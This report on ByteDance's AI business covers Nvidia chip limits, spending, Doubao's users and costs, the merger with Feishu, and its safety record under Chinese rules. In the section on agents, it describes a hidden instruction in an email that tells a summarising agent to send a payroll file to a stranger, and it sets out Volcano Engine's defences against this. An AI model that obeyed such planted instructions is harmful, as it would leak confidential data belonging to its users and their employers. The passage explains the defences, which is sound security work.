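US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so ByteDance can't get the chips it wants just by spending more. The US has approved exports of the H200, an older-generation chip, but China had not yet allowed its companies to import it as of May 2026, according to Feng and Jiang. GMT8 Press' *ByteDance's Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan*, citing Reuters, says ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2026 if H200 sales went ahead. That would have been more than 60% of the preliminary budget for the year.

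In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators had told companies including ByteDance to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In November The Information reported that regulators had barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with Beijing's later delay over the H200.

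ByteDance has responded by giving Chinese chips a larger share of its budget. Outlook Business cites a June 2026 Reuters report that ByteDance was in talks to buy chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai company, and was considering a similar arrangement with Baidu. The Iluvatar chips would be for inference, or running a finished model to answer users. Inference is easier to move to weaker chips than pre-training is, because a single request needs only a few chips, while pre-training needs thousands working together for weeks. ByteDance has also reportedly agreed to buy millions of custom chips from Qualcomm to run its AI agents, which would reduce its dependence on Nvidia but leave it dependent on American suppliers.

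Yicai Global has reported that ByteDance also trains models on Chinese chips, citing Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from August 2025 that the company reportedly pre-trained on them. If so, Seed can complete a full pre-training run without Nvidia's chips, but the report doesn't show how long the run took or what it would have cost on Nvidia's. It is also weak evidence about whether Seed could train its next model this way. The 5 trillion parameters under discussion are about 140 times Seed-OSS's 36 billion, and training at that size would take many more chips, any of which could fail and interrupt the run.

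One of Feng and Jiang's sources cited rising memory costs and ByteDance's growing commitment to AI as reasons for the larger 2026 plan. Some of the extra money therefore buys the same equipment at a higher price, so the company's computing power will grow more slowly than its budget.

ByteDance rents nearly all of its data-centre capacity. Rent is a running cost, so the capital-spending figures leave out part of what the company pays for computing. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that examined 1,000 Chinese data centres and 60 suppliers, estimated in October 2026 that ByteDance uses about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity. That is close to 5 gigawatts of a total exceeding 24, and more than Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu or Huawei uses. In September the South China Morning Post reported talks about another 5 to 6 gigawatts in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, which would roughly double ByteDance's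 capacity in China.

ByteDance is also expanding abroad. It is the main tenant of a data-centre operator in the Malaysian state of Johor, rents space in Norway, and has plans in Thailand, Australia and Brazil. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026) describes a possible second phase at the port of Pecém in the country's north-east. Renting computing power abroad can give a Chinese company access to chips that it cannot bring into China. Some of these sites also serve TikTok, so they are not purely an investment in AI.

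### Doubao's users and costs

So far ByteDance has gained far more users than income. Caixin's *ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao* (2026) reports that QuestMobile, a Chinese company that measures app use, counted 382.3 million monthly users of Doubao in June 2026. That is more than Alibaba's Qwen (167.2 million) and DeepSeek (130 million) combined. More than 200 million people use Doubao every day.

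Between June and September 2026, the average user's monthly visits to Doubao fell by 6.1% and time spent in the app fell by 7.8%, according to QuestMobile figures in 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026). Use of DeepSeek rose, and its users now spend slightly more time in its app, about 137 minutes a month compared with 133 for Doubao.

LatePost reported in June that Doubao earned less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from shopping commissions. That is less than 0.005 yuan per daily user. LatePost estimated the computing cost at tens of millions of yuan a day, based on the public prices that Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, charges for access to its models. Text chat costs a few hundredths of a yuan per user per day, but reasoning, image recognition and voice or video calls can cost tens of times as much.

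Seedance does much better. LatePost put its sales at more than 1 billion yuan a month, or about $2 billion a year, nearly all from businesses. It said this almost covered Doubao's computing costs, which implies that Doubao costs roughly 35 million yuan a day to run. But Seedance's own servers take about 30% of its revenue, leaving around 700 million yuan a month, well short of Doubao's bill. Its growth has also slowed recently. Even so, a loss of about $2 billion a year on Doubao is small beside capital spending of $30 billion or more.

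ByteDance has tried charging users directly. In May 2026 it announced a paid Doubao subscription for June, and the app then lost 6.1 million active users, according to FinanzNachrichten.de (2026). The decline seems to have been brief, since Doubao gained 13.78 million users in June, according to QuestMobile figures reported by TechNode. LatePost expected that persuading people to pay would be harder than getting them to shop through the app.

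### The turn to business customers

According to LatePost, senior ByteDance executives visited Anthropic and then began moving resources from mass-market products such as Doubao to products for businesses. In a January speech, Liang had made Doubao the company's main goal for the year. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026) cites a September LatePost report that ByteDance was cutting one of Doubao's general chat teams, which had roughly 50 people, by about half.

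The largest step came in late July 2026, when ByteDance broke up Lark, its workplace software, called Feishu in China. *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the plan from an internal memo seen by the South China Morning Post. Feishu's product team joined Doubao's under Zhao Qi, who had previously run only Doubao, and its sales and support staff joined Volcano Engine. Doubao's huge audience paid almost nothing, while Feishu had corporate customers and staff who knew how to sell to them. Semafor saw the same search for profitable business customers at Alibaba and Tencent, after years in which Chinese companies gave away technology, vouchers and even cash to attract users.

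The same South China Morning Post report put ByteDance's AI revenue at about $4 billion a year, the most that any Chinese company has publicly claimed. The figure is annualised from a recent period's sales, so ByteDance may not have earned that much in any 12-month period. It equals 6% to 13% of the capital spending reported for 2026. Other Chinese companies have a similar gap between AI spending and revenue. Stan puts AI spending by China's technology giants at $139 billion, with the country's AI labs earning less than 8% of that.

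The comparison is somewhat unfair to ByteDance, because data centres last for years and the same chips help choose videos and advertisements on Douyin and TikTok, which bring in most of the company's money. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the 30% growth in revenue came from better AI. But the $4 billion is revenue before subtracting the cost of the computing behind it.

Usage is growing faster than revenue. ByteDance's models reportedly processed 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, against a target of 250 to 300 trillion. Many of those tokens go to people who use Doubao for free, so reaching the target would raise costs but would increase revenue only if more of the usage came from paying customers.

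Doubao Work, which ByteDance launched on 25 August, combines Doubao's agents with Feishu and is the first big test of the merger. Within three months it had more than 8 million daily users and over 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in annual recurring revenue from businesses, according to company figures in Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026). That is a fast start, though some of the revenue may come from companies that already paid for Feishu.

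Tencent's rival product, WorkBuddy, had more than 10 million daily users and annualised revenue above $500 million at about the same time. Alibaba's office assistant ranked first in October with 46.7 million monthly users, followed by WorkBuddy with 36.7 million and Doubao Work with 19.3 million, according to QuestMobile figures in 界面's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026). Doubao leads among consumers but not yet in the office market, where customers are more likely to pay.

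## Where does ByteDance stand on AI safety and Chinese regulation?

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and companies use it for different things. It can mean registering a chatbot with the authorities and keeping forbidden content out of its answers. It can also mean protecting users and other people from harms such as fraud or videos that misuse their faces. In debates about AGI, safety often means preventing catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or acting in ways its developers can't stop. ByteDance has years of practice with content rules, but its record on harm to other people is mixed, and it has published very little about catastrophic risks.

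### The 2018 apology

In April 2018, well before ByteDance had a chatbot, Chinese regulators ordered it to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for jokes and short videos, because they considered its content vulgar. Zhang published an apology within a day. He wrote that the app had gone against socialist core values and that he had relied too much on technology. He promised to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

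Reviewers can check a video before many people see it, but a chatbot writes a new answer for every user, so ByteDance has to control the model itself.

### What a chatbot provider has to do

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and a provider has to do four main things:

1. Train the model on lawfully obtained data, respect intellectual property, and get consent for personal information where the law requires it.
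2. Test the service. Since 2024 a technical standard has set the pass marks. The provider prepares at least 2,000 questions on 31 risks, which range from calls to overthrow the state to discrimination and copyright infringement, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.
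3. File the algorithm and the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people.
4. Take responsibility for the answers after launch. If the model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also handle complaints and keep minors from becoming dependent on the service.

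ByteDance's Skylark, the model that Doubao first ran on, was among the first to complete the process. Doubao opened to the general public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the rules took effect and before the numerical pass marks existed. The regulator's public list shows each registered model's name, its company and the date, but no test results, so outsiders can't tell how well Skylark did.

ByteDance renamed its Skylark models Doubao in 2024. According to Volcano Engine's *生成式AI安全白皮书* (2025), a customer white paper on generative AI security, the Doubao models it sells have completed both filings. A customer who builds a public chatbot on one of them may still have to file or register the chatbot with the local regulator.

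Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to label what their models make. A picture from Doubao needs a visible mark and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Platforms must check posted files for the hidden mark and tell viewers when it shows that AI made the file. ByteDance has both duties because it runs Doubao and Douyin, where people post such pictures.

In December 2025 the regulator published draft rules for AI that imitates a human personality, which would cover companion apps such as ByteDance's Maoxiang. Providers would have to remind users that they are talking to a machine and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. A human would have to take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide, and minors would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship.

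In May 2026, Beijing issued guidance on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. According to 郑's summary in *字节Seed单设安全部门* (2026), users have the right to know what an agent decides by itself and to make the final decision, and the agent may not go beyond what the user has authorised. The guidance also calls for attack detection, permission controls and third-party testing.

### How ByteDance builds the rules into its models

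The Volcano Engine white paper describes how ByteDance applies these rules during training. Before pre-training, staff filter political, pornographic and illegal material out of the Chinese and English data, and update the filtering rules weekly. They also run spot checks and simulated attacks on each training batch.

Post-training then teaches Doubao how to answer sensitive questions, which the company sorts by severity. A question that crosses a "red line" gets a stock refusal. A high-risk question gets an approved answer based on authoritative sources, and a grey-zone question gets an approved answer with added guidance on values.

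Before a release, staff scan the model again and submit a data-security report, and the model has to pass a final safety check. ByteDance then rolls the model out gradually so the company can return to the previous version if something goes wrong. During emergencies and politically sensitive periods, the company increases content review and assigns a special team.

The white paper is the company's own account, and it also advertises Volcano Engine's security products. DNV, a certification company, provided some outside confirmation in February 2025, when it approved Volcano Engine's AI management system under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. That standard covers a company's procedures, so the certificate is little evidence of how any particular model behaves.

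So ByteDance already has a procedure that can hold back a model. But the white paper's chapter on risks covers stolen models, poisoned data, leaked personal information, hijacked agents and illegal content. It does not mention chemical or biological weapons, or the loss of human control over a model.

### Seedance and Hollywood

The 2023 rules also require providers to respect copyright and people's rights in their own image. ByteDance faced disputes over both within days of releasing Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures sent letters demanding that it stop infringing their copyright, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, then sent its own letter, its first to a major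 AI company.

Disney complained about Seedance's training as well as the videos users were making. ARY News' *ByteDance pledges to prevent unauthorised IP use on AI video tool*, citing a Reuters source, reports that Disney accused ByteDance of training the model on Disney characters without permission. Disney also alleged that ByteDance had supplied the model with a pirated library of characters, including Spider-Man and Darth Vader, as if they were free clip art.

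ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised use "by users". This answers only part of the complaint, because blocking requests for Darth Vader would reduce the number of infringing videos but not settle whether ByteDance had the right to train on Disney's films. To resolve that, the company would need to show that its use was lawful, buy a licence or train a new model without the material.

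ByteDance also didn't specify the safeguards in its statement, as Newswav's *ByteDance says it will add safeguards to AI video tool Seedance 2.0* noted. The Motion Picture Association wrote that it needed "far more than general statements". In March the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026), which advises businesses on intellectual property, noted that ByteDance had still not explained what it would change.

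The company acted more clearly on real people's faces. ForkLog reported a complaint that Seedance had apparently matched a person's face with other clips online. ByteDance then stopped users from uploading real faces as a reference for videos. According to a BBC report relayed by Newswav, ByteDance said it had "paused" such uploads, so the change may not be permanent. It also doesn't stop users from asking for a famous actor by name, and the model may already have learned what the actor looks like.

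Information Age's *China's Seedance AI video model freaks out Hollywood* (2026) quotes Charles Rivkin, the association's chief executive, as saying that ByteDance had launched the service "without meaningful safeguards against infringement". The change to uploads partly supports him, because ByteDance was able to make it within days of the complaints and so could probably have made it before the launch.

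In December, Zhu said Seed was spending heavily to produce its own data and buy data lawfully, according to 邓 and 张. He was talking about the next large model, and the remark does not show where Seedance's training videos came from.

### When the model acts

AI agents can do more direct damage than chatbots because they can change files and send messages. Seed 2.1, released in June 2026, can handle files, use software tools, and write and run code over many steps. ByteDance offers it in Doubao, in its coding tool TRAE and through Volcano Engine. 郑 points out that such a model can misunderstand its user or follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page, document or email.

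Volcano Engine tries to protect AI agents from hidden instructions. For example, an email that a user asks an agent to summarise might contain a hidden instruction to send the company's payroll file to a stranger. Volcano Engine's first defence is to give the agent its own identity, so that it can open the file only if both the agent and the user have permission to read it. The theft fails if the user works in sales and lacks that permission, but this check doesn't help if the user runs the payroll department and has given the agent access. Volcano Engine therefore also offers AgentArmor, software that tracks an agent's actions, compares them with the user's instructions and can block the ones that don't fit.

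The white paper leaves some of the safety work to customers. A business that adapts a model, or offers it to children, may need to add its own content review. This makes sense because the business knows its users better than Volcano Engine does, but the safety of a Doubao-based service then depends partly on companies with much less experience.

### Promises about catastrophic risk

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers agreed to publish plans for managing severe risks. They promised to define how much risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. ByteDance is not on the list in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original 16. Four more companies joined in February 2025, including the Chinese developers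 MiniMax and 01.AI, MLex (2025) reported. The UK government has recorded no additions since.

ByteDance's cloud subsidiary, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), along with Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and 13 others. The signatories promised to appoint a leader for AI safety, set up specialised teams and have experts attack their models before each release to find weaknesses. They also promised to tell the public about their safety measures and their models' limitations. No other part of ByteDance is listed, so it is unclear how far the promises bind Seed, which develops the company's models.

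The two texts are similar, but Singer (2025) points out in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines and what a company will do if a model crosses them, while the Chinese commitments give more space to data and infrastructure security. The Chinese commitments call for "realistic safety risk baselines" but contain no promise to stop development, so a company could keep all of them and still release a very dangerous model.

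The alliance's commitments mentioned research on "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. That phrase is missing from the expanded version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*, which CnAISDA, a network of Chinese research institutions, released in July 2025. The new version adds a commitment for companies to study how people might misuse advanced AI in high-risk situations. CnAISDA released it without a list of signatories, so it doesn't show whether ByteDance accepted the additions.

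A frontier safety framework, the kind of plan the Seoul signatories promised, links dangerous abilities to specific precautions. Anthropic's, for example, requires stronger protection once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists 12 companies that had published such a framework by December 2025. Neither ByteDance nor any other Chinese company is on the list.

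### Seed's safety department

Seed announced its Model-Alignment & Preparedness department in an internal email in October 2026. The department took over Seed's Responsible AI team and some members of the Chat team. Alignment means making a model act as people intend and stay within safety limits, and preparedness means getting ready for the dangers of more capable models. The department's work includes writing rules for how models should behave, testing their safety, training them for alignment, building safeguards and watching for problems after release.

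According to DoNews' *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门* (2026), which relays The Paper's report on the email, the department will also guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and work openly with outside researchers and independent testers. These plans are the clearest signs so far that Seed takes catastrophic misuse seriously.

The Paper described Seed as the first frontier laboratory in China with a separate department of this kind, and Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) repeats the claim. Most Chinese model developers had left such work to company-wide compliance teams. Seed also has a commercial reason for the change, since its managers reportedly believe that safety will determine whether customers can use its models on a large scale. Companies will hesitate to let an agent into their systems if they can't predict what it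 will do.

Seed began looking for 10 safety researchers worldwide and promised long-term investment, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Ten is a small number compared with Seed's staff of about 1,000, but the safety department also includes people who moved from other teams, and ByteDance has not disclosed how many.

The department's power matters more than its size. 郑 found no public information on whether it has a say in releases, or whether it can demand more tests or suspend a feature. Its head reports to Wu, who is also responsible for delivering Seed's next model, so Wu will have a conflict of interest if a safety test threatens the schedule.

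ByteDance has another new unit with a similar name, "AI data and security". Cheng reports in *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* that the unit's core job is to supply training data for ByteDance's models. The unit therefore adds little evidence about ByteDance's stance on catastrophic risk.

Zhu gave a talk in December, seven weeks after ByteDance created its safety department. 邓 and 张 summarise the talk in 25 points, none of which concerns safety. That omission is weak evidence of the company's priorities, because journalists chose the points and Zhu's subject was research strategy. The new department is stronger evidence.

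Outside ratings don't help much either. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades nine companies, including three Chinese ones (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu), but not ByteDance. It also uses only evidence collected by 3 June, four months before Seed created the department.

### Can regulation replace a public plan?

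Critics argue that a company seeking AGI should tell the public how it will handle the dangers. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized the three Chinese companies they graded for not doing so. None had published a full safety framework, and the reviewers called relying entirely on government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. They did not examine ByteDance, but it too is missing from METR's list.

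AI laboratories can work in China and still publish their safety work. Shanghai AI Lab, which is state-backed, published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025 (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*). It also published, with Concordia AI, the results of risk tests on Chinese and foreign models. ByteDance has far more money than most laboratories and could do the same.

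The reply is that Chinese companies answer to the state before they release a public chatbot, and may give it unpublished information. The filing rules support the first claim, and the government backing for the industry commitments gives some support to the second. Singer notes that the think tank behind those commitments belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and that earlier pledges from the same alliance later became the basis for regulation. The Seoul commitments let companies share sensitive details with governments instead of the public, but still require a published framework.

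A reader commented under the article by Elmgren and colleagues that DeepSeek and other large companies reported in July 2025 on how they had carried out the Chinese commitments. If so, there has been some follow-up, but the reader did not name ByteDance.

This reply is weak because the required tests mainly concern what a chatbot says. A model could pass them all and still be able to help with a cyberattack its testers had not thought of. The filing rules also apply only to services offered to the public, so Seed could train a much more powerful model and use it for internal research without filing it. Some of the dangers of AGI might first appear during such internal use.

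Chinese testing is beginning to cover more of these dangers. In February 2026 the same ministry's think tank updated its safety benchmark and gave much more attention to frontier risks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. ByteDance may already have tested its models for such risks and reported the results to the authorities, but outsiders can't check this.

A company can publish a safety framework and still be unsafe. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near dangerous thresholds. Its reviewers could see this because the promises were public. If ByteDance has made similar promises to Chinese regulators, it could weaken them without the public knowing.
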